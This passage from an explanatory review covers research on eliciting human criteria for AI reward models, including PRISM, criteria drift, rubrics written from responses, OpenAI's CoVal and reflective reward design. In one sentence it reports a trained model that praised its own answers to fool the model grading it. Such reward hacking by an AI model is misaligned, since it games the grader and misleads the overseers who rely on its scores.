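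Overall model quality alone doesn't seem to explain the result, although the seven reputation scores had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. If it did, it shouldn't matter which priority is paired with which reputation. But when the researchers paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they removed overall quality from the scores, the average γ was 0.29, still well above zero.

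People who say an attribute matters to them favour models known for it, but the effect is modest. A rise of one standard deviation in stated priority shifts the weight by less than one rating point, whereas the answers to a single prompt are typically 52 points apart. The effect is also hard to use in a reward model, because a model's reputation score is the same for all its outputs.

### Four explanations for the weak link

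The working paper considers four explanations for these results, and more than one of them may be true.

Limited self-knowledge is the explanation with the longest history in psychology. Researchers can infer from many judgements how much weight a judge gives each piece of information, then ask the judge to report those weights. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 work on such comparisons, along with later reviews. The reported and inferred weights match only in part. But if limited self-knowledge fully explained the PRISM result, the link should have stayed weak no matter how the researchers measured the attributes, and it did not.

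PRISM is also a poor test of any individual's self-knowledge, because the median participant held only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.021, so even someone with perfect insight could not match weights estimated this unreliably.

Poor measurement of the named attributes fits the evidence better. The proxies hardly tracked perceptions, and the link grew stronger when the measure consisted of perceptions. But the way the reputation scores are built could also explain the stronger link. Each score averages many people's judgements, which cancels out much of the noise, whereas the lens composites predicted new perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. Reputation may do better because it is more reliable, not because it is closer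 to what people meant. The checks on overall quality don't settle this. They also don't remove the problem that participants only described responses they had already chosen as the best.

The remaining explanation is that people want different things in different situations. A slider records one number for creativity, whether the person is thinking of a poem or a tax return. In PRISM, the penalty for a refusal was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and the reward for relevance to the prompt was 1.43 points smaller. For most features, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. A more accurate slider would not solve this, because no single number could describe what a person wants in every conversation.

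### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants had no slider for response length, but some stated a preference in the written comments they left after each conversation. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used a set of rules to search these comments for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail". They found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

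These requests did predict ratings. For each conversation, the researchers calculated a score: the share of the person's other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones. An increase of 1 in this score lowered the weight on length by 6.16 points. Someone who asked for shorter answers in a fifth of their other conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who asked for neither. They would probably still favour longer responses, but less strongly.

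The result held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations (coefficient −3.50), so people weren't merely describing ratings they had just given. Oddly, requests from the same conversation showed no clear link with that conversation's ratings.

When the researchers put requests and relative priorities from the sliders into one model, the effect of the requests stayed about the same and the priorities made no detectable difference. The unstandardised slider scores did add some predictive power, mainly because people who wanted an AI system to share their values rewarded length less. Nobody had predicted that pattern, and it may not recur in other data.

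The crude rules flagged only about a fifth of the requests that an independent coder found, missing indirect ones such as a wish for more examples. The coder agreed with about three-quarters of the requests the rules did flag. The analysis was also exploratory.

Another difficulty is that the requests differ from the sliders in two ways: they concern something concrete, and people wrote them after reading responses. If the concrete subject is what matters, a developer could add a question about length to the questionnaire. But if people needed to read responses first, that question might do no better than the existing ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment in which researchers would ask people about abstract and concrete qualities before showing them any outputs.

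### Predicting a person's next choice

The working paper uses conversations held back from training to test whether personal information improves predictions, which may matter more to a developer than why the link is weak. A general model with no personal information about the participant ranked two responses correctly 65.8% of the time. The researchers then added one kind of information at a time.

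| Change to the general model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add sliders, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add sliders, linked to models' reputations | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Add feature weights from the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add the person's liking for particular models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
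| Add written comments from other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Use a more flexible general model, with nothing personal | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, whereas the better general model gets one more right in 90. The sliders did not help, and people's own earlier ratings hardly helped either, so the failure isn't specific to questionnaires.

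The exploratory analysis found stable differences between people in how much weight they gave to length, so they don't all want the same thing. The average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, which would put about two-thirds of them between 0.06 and 0.40. But six conversations are too few to show where a particular person falls in that range.

Comparing questionnaire answers with observed choices should be fairer when each person makes more judgements. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected 100 choices from each of 60 readers. The readers first answered questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued in a text, such as original style or rich characters. They then chose between pairs of literary passages of about 150 words. The survey came first because reading the passages might have changed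 how readers saw their own taste.

The main result strongly favours observing readers' choices over surveying them. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, while the best method that relied on survey answers to tell readers apart reached 62% to 63%. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences are of limited use.

But the first figure is probably too high. The researchers trained each model for ten rounds and reported the round that did best on the test pairs. With at most ten pairs in each test, one lucky guess adds at least ten percentage points. A simpler method, which used the same 90 choices without picking the best round, was right only about 62% of the time. A general language model given a reader's survey answers and demographics, but none of their choices, was right 61.4% of the time.

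On that comparison, the survey did almost as well as 90 choices. The survey may not account for all of this result, because the language model predicted majority choices about as well as the best trained model even when it had no information about the readers.

LiteraryTaste has a similar measurement problem, because a reader who sincerely values a gripping plot can find little plot in a 150-word passage. The survey also had no question about whether readers prefer human or model writing. Some pairs compared the two, and only six of the 60 readers preferred the human passages more often.

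PRISM-X goes beyond predicting choices and trains models on them. The 530 participants compared four versions of Llama, an openly available language model. One was unmodified. Another was trained on the pooled PRISM ratings, and a third on the same ratings with an added component that learned each person's preferences. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the participant. For some people, this contained only demographics. For others, it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, earlier conversations and ratings.

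Participants preferred the individually trained model's first response in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5%, and the unmodified model's in 22.0%. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from preferences that participants shared. The difference between the two trained models was of borderline statistical significance. After full conversations, participants rated the individually trained model 1.46 points higher out of 100 than the pooled model.

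The model with a description of the participant did worst, at 17.7%. This is limited evidence against stated preferences, because that model also wrote the shortest responses, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the unmodified model and 355 for the trained ones. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, it was no longer clearly worse than the unmodified model in people's choices and rankings. They also note that the models were small and the instructions not optimised, so a more capable model might make better use of the same description.

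Outdated answers are an unlikely explanation. When participants saw the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, and fewer than half made any changes. People easily agree with their own words, but the edits participants made were mostly small. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%.

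Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, written preferences and four conversations, and asked it to rank the conversations as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own rankings and ratings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. The written preferences may account for some of GPT-4o's success, but it could also have done better than chance by favouring the longer and more specific responses that most people liked.

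## How do people's criteria change once they see outputs?

PRISM participants asked for shorter or longer answers only after reading some. Those requests predicted their ratings, but the sliders did not. Reading outputs may have helped participants notice requirements they already had, in which case a developer should collect criteria after showing outputs. It may also have made them care about whatever the outputs happened to contain. If that is the main effect, the reward will reflect the tendencies of the models that wrote the outputs.

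### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's criteria as they judge outputs. They watched nine practitioners experienced in building products on language models check a model's work on 100 tweets. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet and describe each one in a sentence. The practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to list criteria and grade outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then wrote several automatic tests for each criterion and kept the one that best matched the person's grades.

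The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them said that grading had revealed rules that were not in the prompt. Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. But grading first did not settle people's criteria, because they still changed them as they graded more outputs, and some went back to change earlier grades.

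Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine their criteria before judging outputs, but nine sessions of up to 40 minutes are too little evidence to establish this. All nine practitioners also had GPT-4 suggest criteria at some point, and they typically deleted some and added one or two of their own. Part of the change in their criteria may therefore come from correcting GPT-4's list rather than revising their own views.

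Criteria might also settle if people had more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, so new outputs should prompt new changes. They point out that teachers revise their marking schemes as they meet new mistakes. A longer study could check this by counting how often people change their criteria for every ten outputs they grade. If the changes stop while the outputs come from the same model and return when the researchers switch to another, criteria settle, but only for one model at a time. The 2024 sessions were too short to test this. Only three of the nine practitioners revised their criteria in a second round, though more than half said they would have liked to do more.

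### Adding a criterion and reinterpreting one

People sometimes add a criterion because an output has a fault they hadn't thought of. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which a dietitian read advice for a man who wanted to lose weight. One output recommended diets the dietitian considered potentially harmful, so the dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling.

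People also reinterpret criteria they already have. Two of the practitioners in the EvalGen sessions wanted the extracted names to be proper nouns, and at first they rejected any output with a single exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

A reinterpreted criterion is harder for a developer to handle than an added one. When someone adds a criterion, their earlier judgements on the other criteria still stand, so the developer only has to check old outputs against the new one. But reinterpreting a criterion changes what the grades mean, even if the wording stays the same. For example, an output with two proper nouns out of three is bad under the first reading and good under the second. Grades from both periods would therefore give a reward model contradictory training signals for nearly identical outputs.

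Consistent grades don't rule out this problem. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to match earlier grades, not because the output seemed bad. Shankar and colleagues say this is good labelling practice but bad for alignment, because the grade no longer shows what the person thinks of the output.

Grading can also reveal that two people mean different things by the same criterion. All nine practitioners had a rule against hashtags in the output. One thought the model should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike", while another thought it could extract Nike without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, which only checked for the symbol, so it matched the second person's grades but not the first's. More grading could not fix this, because every test EvalGen wrote for the criterion relied on the same interpretation.

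### Criteria before and after reading outputs

Szymanski and colleagues separated the two stages that the EvalGen sessions had mixed. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users, five who had consulted a dietitian or nutritionist and five who had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each person worked on three requests in their field. The nutrition requests concerned a breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. In the mathematics requests, students asked for a hint on an equation, feedback on a wrong solution and an explanation of the quadratic formula.

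For each request, participants first spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then read three outputs from different language models and spent about 15 minutes refining their criteria or adding new ones. Five language models also wrote and revised criteria in the same two stages.

The table below adds up the average number of criteria that Szymanski and colleagues report for each topic. The last two columns show the share of criteria about presentation (understandable language, visual formatting and tone).

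| Who wrote the criteria | Before outputs | After outputs | Presentation, before | Presentation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 | 2% | 26% |
| Lay users, nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 | 13% | 27% |
| Language models, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 | 7% | 3% |
| Mathematics teachers | 14.4 | 17.4 | 7% | 20% |
| Lay users, mathematics | 13.4 | 14.4 | 13% | 25% |
| Language models, mathematics | 25.8 | 17.6 | 12% | 10% |

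The experts contributed many criteria before they saw any outputs. One dietitian specified that recommended cereals should contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. The teachers named the solution strategies that a good hint should mention. These criteria came from the experts' professional knowledge rather than from the prompt.

After reading the outputs, experts often wrote criteria to correct them. A dietitian who read that a cereal was "likely high" in sugar added a rule that the answer should say "high" whenever added sugar exceeds 20% of the daily value. A teacher who read a long explanation of the discriminant, part of the quadratic formula, added that the answer should leave it out. Experts also asked for things they had barely mentioned before. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable language when they had seen only the prompts,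 but an average of 4.2 each after reading outputs.

Lay users cared about presentation from the start, asking for plain language, clear headings and lists of ingredients. Seeing the outputs made them notice more gaps. One asked for a calorie threshold, and another wanted explanations of which diets help with losing weight and which with building muscle. A third wanted the AI system to guide a student towards the answer before pointing out the error.

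The language models mostly restated the prompt in the first stage and described the outputs in the second. Unlike the people, they did not add criteria for content that was missing or wrong. Their criteria sometimes contradicted the experts'. For example, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while one model added a criterion requiring a breakdown of the next steps.

Szymanski and colleagues also found that criteria from all three sources converged on features of the outputs. After reading an output that began by calling the cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say right away whether a product is a good choice. One model wrote a criterion about sugar content only after an output had mentioned it, although a dietitian had thought of it from the prompt. The researchers say that the convergence included layout and tone. Their counts support this for people,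 since the share of people's criteria that concerned presentation rose in every group and more than doubled in all but one. The models' share, however, fell slightly.

The second-stage counts combine new criteria with revised ones, so they don't separate what people added from what they reinterpreted. A lower count after seeing outputs also doesn't mean that people stopped caring about a topic. Before reading outputs, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about asking the user follow-up questions, compared with 0.6 afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete outputs may have narrowed people's focus, but a dietitian who had already written such a criterion had no reason to write it again.

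### Outputs, extra time or a second attempt

Participants always read the outputs in the second stage, so the changes could have had other causes. By then, participants had also had more time to think and were attempting the same task again. The second stage was 50% longer than the first, and the researchers had asked for refinements and additions. A teacher who forgot about layout in the first ten minutes might have remembered it later without reading any outputs.

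Some changes clearly came from the outputs, such as the correction of "likely high". But nobody knows how many of the dietitians' 25.6 second-stage criteria came from them.

A control group could answer this. Researchers would randomly divide the dietitians into two groups and have everyone write criteria from the prompt for ten minutes. One group would then read three outputs and revise their criteria, as before. The other would get the same instructions and the same time to revise, but would read an unrelated text of equal length. If the first group wrote 25 criteria each and the second wrote 18, the outputs would account for about seven of the 25, and time and a second attempt for the rest. The researchers would also need to compare the content of the criteria, because the two groups could write the same number about different things.

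This control group would show whether outputs change criteria, but not whether the changes are improvements. Szymanski and colleagues themselves ask how much of the change they observed was genuine criteria drift and how much was a response to these particular outputs. They compare the latter to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and does badly on anything new. A psychologist might call it anchoring, the influence of an example on later judgements.

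Researchers could separate insight from overfitting by showing different outputs to different people. If half the dietitians read one set and half read another, criteria that both halves add are less likely to depend on a particular set. Those criteria could still reflect features common to the outputs of most current models, such as frequent bullet points. Researchers could also have each person rate new outputs later, to see whether the revised criteria predict those ratings better than the original ones do. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether either set of criteria leads to more reliable scores.

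They nevertheless recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs and review outputs afterwards if resources allow. They cite advice from education that teachers should write a marking scheme before reading students' work, so that the work does not bias the standard. Teachers can follow this advice and still revise their schemes while marking, as they have been observed to do. A developer can likewise revise the original criteria but keep a copy of them, to see what changed after people read the outputs.

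### Criteria that fit only one example

Overfitting was easier to see in *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a study at IBM in which 15 practitioners wrote criteria for a language model that acted as judge. They evaluated summaries of a news article, answers from a human resources chatbot, and invitations to an office Christmas party, which had to be inclusive. After writing a criterion, they compared the model's verdicts with their own and revised the criterion until they were satisfied, running 131 evaluations in total.

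When practitioners judged outputs one at a time, 37% of their changes made a definition more specific. One person first wrote that the email should be inclusive and mention different cultures, then added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". For the summaries, some criteria became so specific that they fitted only one article. One of these, written for an article about the auction of a dress worn by the actress Vivien Leigh, required a summary to describe the dress, with its price and date. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied examples so that they write criteria that apply more widely.

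Not all of these changes reflect a change in what people wanted. The practitioners were also trying to get the judge to agree with them, and adding detail can simply make an instruction clearer to a machine. Someone who adds "festive" may have had such words in mind all along.

People also held different standards after seeing the same kind of output. Some practitioners thought an inclusive invitation should mention every major holiday, and others that it should mention none.

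Practitioners sometimes changed their own verdicts to match the judge's, especially after reading its explanations. One said the judge had been more accurate than they were on their own criterion. That practitioner may have corrected a hasty judgement, or may have abandoned a sound one because of the explanation. Agreement with the judge rises either way, so the rise doesn't prove that the criteria have improved.

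### Rubrics that language models write from responses

Researchers have also measured whether rubrics work better in training when their writer has seen responses, but the writer is usually a language model. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with rubrics that people had written for each prompt. During training, a second model, o3-mini, compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the current version of the model being trained and one from an earlier version. It described how the two differed and turned the differences into new criteria. Eight pairs yielded about eight new criteria per prompt, which the researchers added to the original rubric.

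They give two reasons for doing this. Rubrics written in advance tend to cover what a good answer should contain more than what it should avoid. If a rubric for a chemistry question only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky, an answer that does so gets full marks even if it adds irrelevant facts. Training can also produce faults that nobody expected. In earlier work they cite, a model had learned to praise its own answers, for example by claiming that its advice was the most relevant, and this fooled the model that graded them.

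The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, when trained with different rubrics. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a language model compares answers.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by o3-mini in advance | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
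| People's rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| People's rubric plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| People's rubric plus criteria from pairs (current and original model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| People's rubric plus criteria from pairs (current and previous version) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs did best on every measure in the table, though the fixed general criteria came within 0.1 points of one version on the length-adjusted score. Part of the gain probably came from longer answers, because the best version raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.6 points over people's rubrics alone, but by only 2.4 points after the adjustment for length. In separate experiments on scientific and mathematical prompts, criteria from pairs raised accuracy on difficult science questions from 36.2% to about 38%, while criteria from single responses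 lowered it to 33.6%.

Like the dietitians' experiment, this one doesn't control for the benefit of a second attempt, which the rubrics with added criteria had in addition to the responses. To isolate the effect of seeing responses, o3-mini would have to add about eight criteria to each rubric from the prompt alone. The fixed general criteria don't provide this control because they were the same for every prompt. The comparison between single responses and pairs is more informative, since o3-mini saw at least one response in both cases. But the single responses came from the original model, while the pairs were updated as the model changed.

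Rezaei and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, and that a rubric includes only some of them. The error in each training step is then at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, adding the one with weight 3 halves that total. The argument depends on the list of true criteria being fixed and on every added criterion belonging on it. Criteria drift casts doubt on whether the list is fixed, and a criterion copied from a bad response would not belong on it.

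Some methods make such copying more likely. *QUBRIC* (2026) has a language model write a rubric from a better and a worse response, and instructs it to treat content found in both as probably essential. If two reviews of a grant application both open with a compliment, the rubric could require one. A shared mistake could become a requirement in the same way.

How carefully the model examines the responses may also matter. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model first analyses how two responses differ on the points that matter for the task, then writes the rubric. These rubrics predicted preferences better than rubrics written in a single step, which tended to contain generic criteria that did not fit the two responses.

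These results are only indirect evidence about people. Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the responses and not to use its own knowledge, whereas the dietitians used their knowledge to spot what was missing. Language models also judged the answers on both benchmarks in the table. The results suggest that seeing responses helps a model write a more useful rubric for training, but a person reading the same responses may notice different things. OpenAI's CoVal project, covered in the next section, is closer to the human case because people in it state their criteria with responses in front of them.

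## How are judgements of concrete outputs turned into stated values and rewards?

A rating shows which output a person preferred but not why. Researchers can ask for the reason while the person can still see the outputs, and use the answer to score new ones. For example, OpenAI's CoVal combines criteria from about 1,000 people into a rubric for each prompt. A system from the University of Waterloo interviews one person about a few examples and gives the transcript to a language model, which judges new cases on that person's behalf. Both predict people's judgements better than chance, but neither can show how much seeing the outputs contributed.

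### Collecting criteria for CoVal

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that people with different values would want answered differently, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. OpenAI based these synthetic prompts on parts of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A language model came up with several views of the ideal answer to each prompt and then wrote responses to match them.

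About 1,000 people in 19 countries worked through up to 20 prompts each. For every prompt, they did the following:

1. They ranked four responses.
2. They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a response should do what the criterion described, a negative one that it should avoid it, and the size of the number showed how much the person cared.
3. If they wished, they wrote criteria of their own and rated those too. Other participants did not see these, so each has only one rating.

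Language-model classifiers then removed unusable written criteria. Some weren't criteria at all ("Yes"), some contradicted themselves by asking the model to be neutral and also take a side, and others were unclear or had little to do with the prompt. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The average prompt had 15.4 criteria and about 17 participants. Six of the criteria were ready-made, so participants must have written the other nine or so.

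### Full and core rubrics

Hitzig and colleagues released two rubrics for each prompt. One of them, CoVal-full, keeps all the criteria, including ones that conflict. For example, for a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, raters on average favoured both leaving out religious commentary and including the relevant Islamic context.

CoVal-core has at most four criteria per prompt, and about 95% of prompts have exactly four. A language model produced it, with human review. The model first rewrote every criterion as something a response should do. For example, "The model hints that those less-well off are lazy", which had a negative average rating, became an instruction not to imply this. The model then merged overlapping criteria and picked the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other.

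Merging criteria can change what they require. In the basic income rubric, one criterion required a discussion of whether the payment would reduce people's incentive to work. Another, informally worded and probably written by a participant, required the model to consider a payment that prevents starvation but doesn't cover all of a person's bills. The core rubric combines the two, so a response has to discuss work incentives, including how a subsistence-level payment could preserve them. A quarter of the score on this prompt therefore depends partly on what may be one person's policy idea.

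Selection can also hide a disagreement. In another prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Average ratings were favourable for both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core rubric includes neither. Its criteria are a warning about legal risks, a challenge to the stereotype, a mention of the business advantages of women in leadership, and no encouragement of men-only advertising. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubrics often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

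### The scoring rule

To score a response with the full rubric, Hitzig and colleagues add up a contribution from each criterion it satisfies:

score = (sum of r × n^(1/4) over the satisfied criteria) / (highest achievable score)

Here r is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people gave a criterion an average rating of +6. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so satisfying the criterion adds 12. If one person wrote a second criterion and rated it −4, satisfying it subtracts 4. The highest achievable total is 12, for a response that satisfies the first criterion but not the second. Each response's total is divided by this maximum, so a response that satisfies both criteria gets (12 − 4) / 12, or 0.67, and one that satisfies only the second gets −4 / 12, or −0.33.

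The fourth root is a compromise between counting every rater in full and ignoring the number of raters. The table shows the same example under all three rules.

| Effect of the number of raters | First criterion | Second criterion | Score for satisfying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average rating only) | 6 | −4 | 0.33 |
| Fourth root | 12 | −4 | 0.67 |
| Full (sum of ratings) | 96 | −4 | 0.96 |

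Even with the fourth root, criteria that only one person has rated can together outweigh those that many people have rated. Suppose 16 people give each of the six ready-made criteria an average rating of +5, while nine participants each write a criterion and rate it +8. The ready-made criteria then total 60 points and the written ones 72. These ratings are invented, but high ratings for written criteria are plausible because people who write a criterion probably care about it.

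Averaging also removes the criteria that divide people most. If eight people rate a criterion +8 and eight rate it −8, its average is zero and it has no effect on the score, although all 16 care strongly about it. When this happens for a prompt, Hitzig and colleagues recommend looking at results under different weightings or for different groups instead of relying on one ranking.

The core score is the share of criteria that a response satisfies. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking satisfied all four criteria. GPT-5-Chat satisfied two, because its response didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love and lacked the required conversation starters and short script. Someone who thinks an AI system shouldn't push parents to express unconditional love can delete that criterion and recalculate. GPT-5-Thinking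 still scores higher, with three out of three against two out of three.

Such scores are easy to check, but they give no partial credit. When a user asked how to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents, GPT-5-Chat refused and said that the plan was illegal everywhere. It still got zero for explaining the illegality, the same as a response that never mentioned the law would have got, because that criterion also covered criminal penalties, which GPT-5-Chat did not spell out.

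### Testing the scores on new responses

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts. They brought back 685 of the original participants, who saw only prompts they had worked on before, and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. Participants ranked three responses to each prompt. One was the crowd's favourite from the first study. Another was that favourite after a language model had revised it up to three times, each time incorporating another criterion from the full rubric. For the third, the model made the same number of revisions but aimed only for general helpfulness and clarity.

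When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This held for both rubrics and for both returning and new participants. Small differences in score predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance, while large differences were much more reliable predictors.

The researchers also averaged the participants' rankings to get one crowd ordering for each prompt. The full rubric, with fifteen criteria, put 75% of the pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the core rubric, with four, did so for 76%. An averaged ordering is easier to predict than one person's because it is less noisy.

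The choice of responses may have inflated these figures. A response rewritten to satisfy the rubric should usually get the highest score of the three. If it always does, two of the three comparisons depend only on whether the crowd likes that response better than the others. If the crowd preferred it to each of the others on 87.5% of prompts, and the rubric ordered the remaining two at chance, agreement would be (0.875 + 0.875 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75. The reported result is therefore possible even if the rubric can't rank responses that nobody has tailored to it. Comparing only the two rewritten versions would be more informative, because both had the same number of revisions, but the headline figures pool all three pairs.

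On the four original responses, which nobody had tailored to the rubric, agreement with the crowd was only 0.61 for the full rubric and 0.58 for the core. One might expect the best match here, because participants wrote their criteria after reading these responses. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly because the original responses' scores were more spread out. But their finding about score differences implies that a wider spread should have made the original responses easier to order.

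The study also cannot show that seeing responses improved anyone's criteria, because every participant ranked the responses before rating or writing a criterion. Some criteria may only justify a ranking the person had just made, and the six ready-made criteria may have influenced what people wrote. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would need a control group who see no responses, as they would in the dietitians' experiment.

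### The 2025 update of the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company had already used the rankings from the first study to look for changes to its Model Spec. Participants ranked four responses without reading the Spec. A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and the researchers compared the two rankings. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

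OpenAI tried two ways to turn these disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and written justifications, proposed new wording, and kept the changes that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' justifications supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people would want an AI system to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But no researcher could read the answers of a much larger crowd this closely.

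After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging a single response, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

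The 80% figure is surprisingly high compared with CoVal's 0.61. For largely the same responses, a general document seems to have predicted people's rankings better than criteria those people had written or rated for each prompt. The two figures may not measure agreement in the same way, so the real gap could be smaller. The ranker could also weigh considerations against each other, whereas CoVal only adds up points. And OpenAI had trained the ranker's underlying model on data about human preferences, so it may have been able to predict the rankings without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec.

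### Reflection through dialogue

CoVal combines many people's criteria, which is a problem if they disagree about what a value means. The Waterloo system instead builds a separate reward for each person. Blair, Larson and Law describe the same two experiments in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They assume that people construct many of their preferences in new situations, and that a conversation can help.

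In the first experiment, 21 participants watched an agent in a simple computer world, a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner. The agent could pick apples and collect rubbish anywhere on the grid, and participants judged whether it behaved respectfully. In the second, nine participants decided whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, when either choice would harm someone.

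The system worked as follows:

1. It chose varied examples. Starting from more than 1,000 recorded behaviours, it converted each into numbers, sorted them into groups of similar behaviours (a method called k-means clustering), and took the one closest to the centre of each group.
2. It asked for explanations. The person watched each example and wrote one to three sentences about whether the agent was respectful and why.
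3. It prompted reflection. A language model guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others, such as whether the agent helped to pick up rubbish. The person said whether the guess was right and whether the other features mattered, and could then explain the examples again.
4. It asked about unclear cases. The language model used the conversation so far to judge further behaviours, and the person explained the one it was least sure about.
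5. It judged new cases. The model read the whole conversation and gave each new behaviour a reward of 1 if it fitted the person's definition and 0 if it did not.

For step 4, the system calculated uncertainty as 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities the model gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.90, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The full procedure repeats this step until no case's uncertainty exceeds a set limit, but the experiments allowed only one round, to save time. The system learned from four examples per person in the first experiment and six in the second.

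Participants' definitions of respect differed considerably. Blair and colleagues found 12 features in participants' explanations. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each, and only one pair used exactly the same set. Some participants used conditional rules, such as accepting an agent entering a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done so first. A language model can apply such a rule directly from the transcript, but CoVal's sum of points can't express it unless someone writes the condition into a single criterion.

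### How much the dialogue helped

After the dialogue, every participant labelled the same 50 cases. Blair and colleagues used 20 of them to test how well different methods predicted each person's labels. One comparison method gave the language model the person's explanations without the reflective dialogue. The others were small neural networks trained on labels for the other 30 cases, either from that person alone or from all participants.

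| Method | Respect (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The respect figures are the average of accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would give 50%. The full dialogue beat the version without reflection by 9 percentage points on respect (95% interval 5 to 13) and by 12 on the car (4 to 27). The second interval is wide because there were only nine participants.

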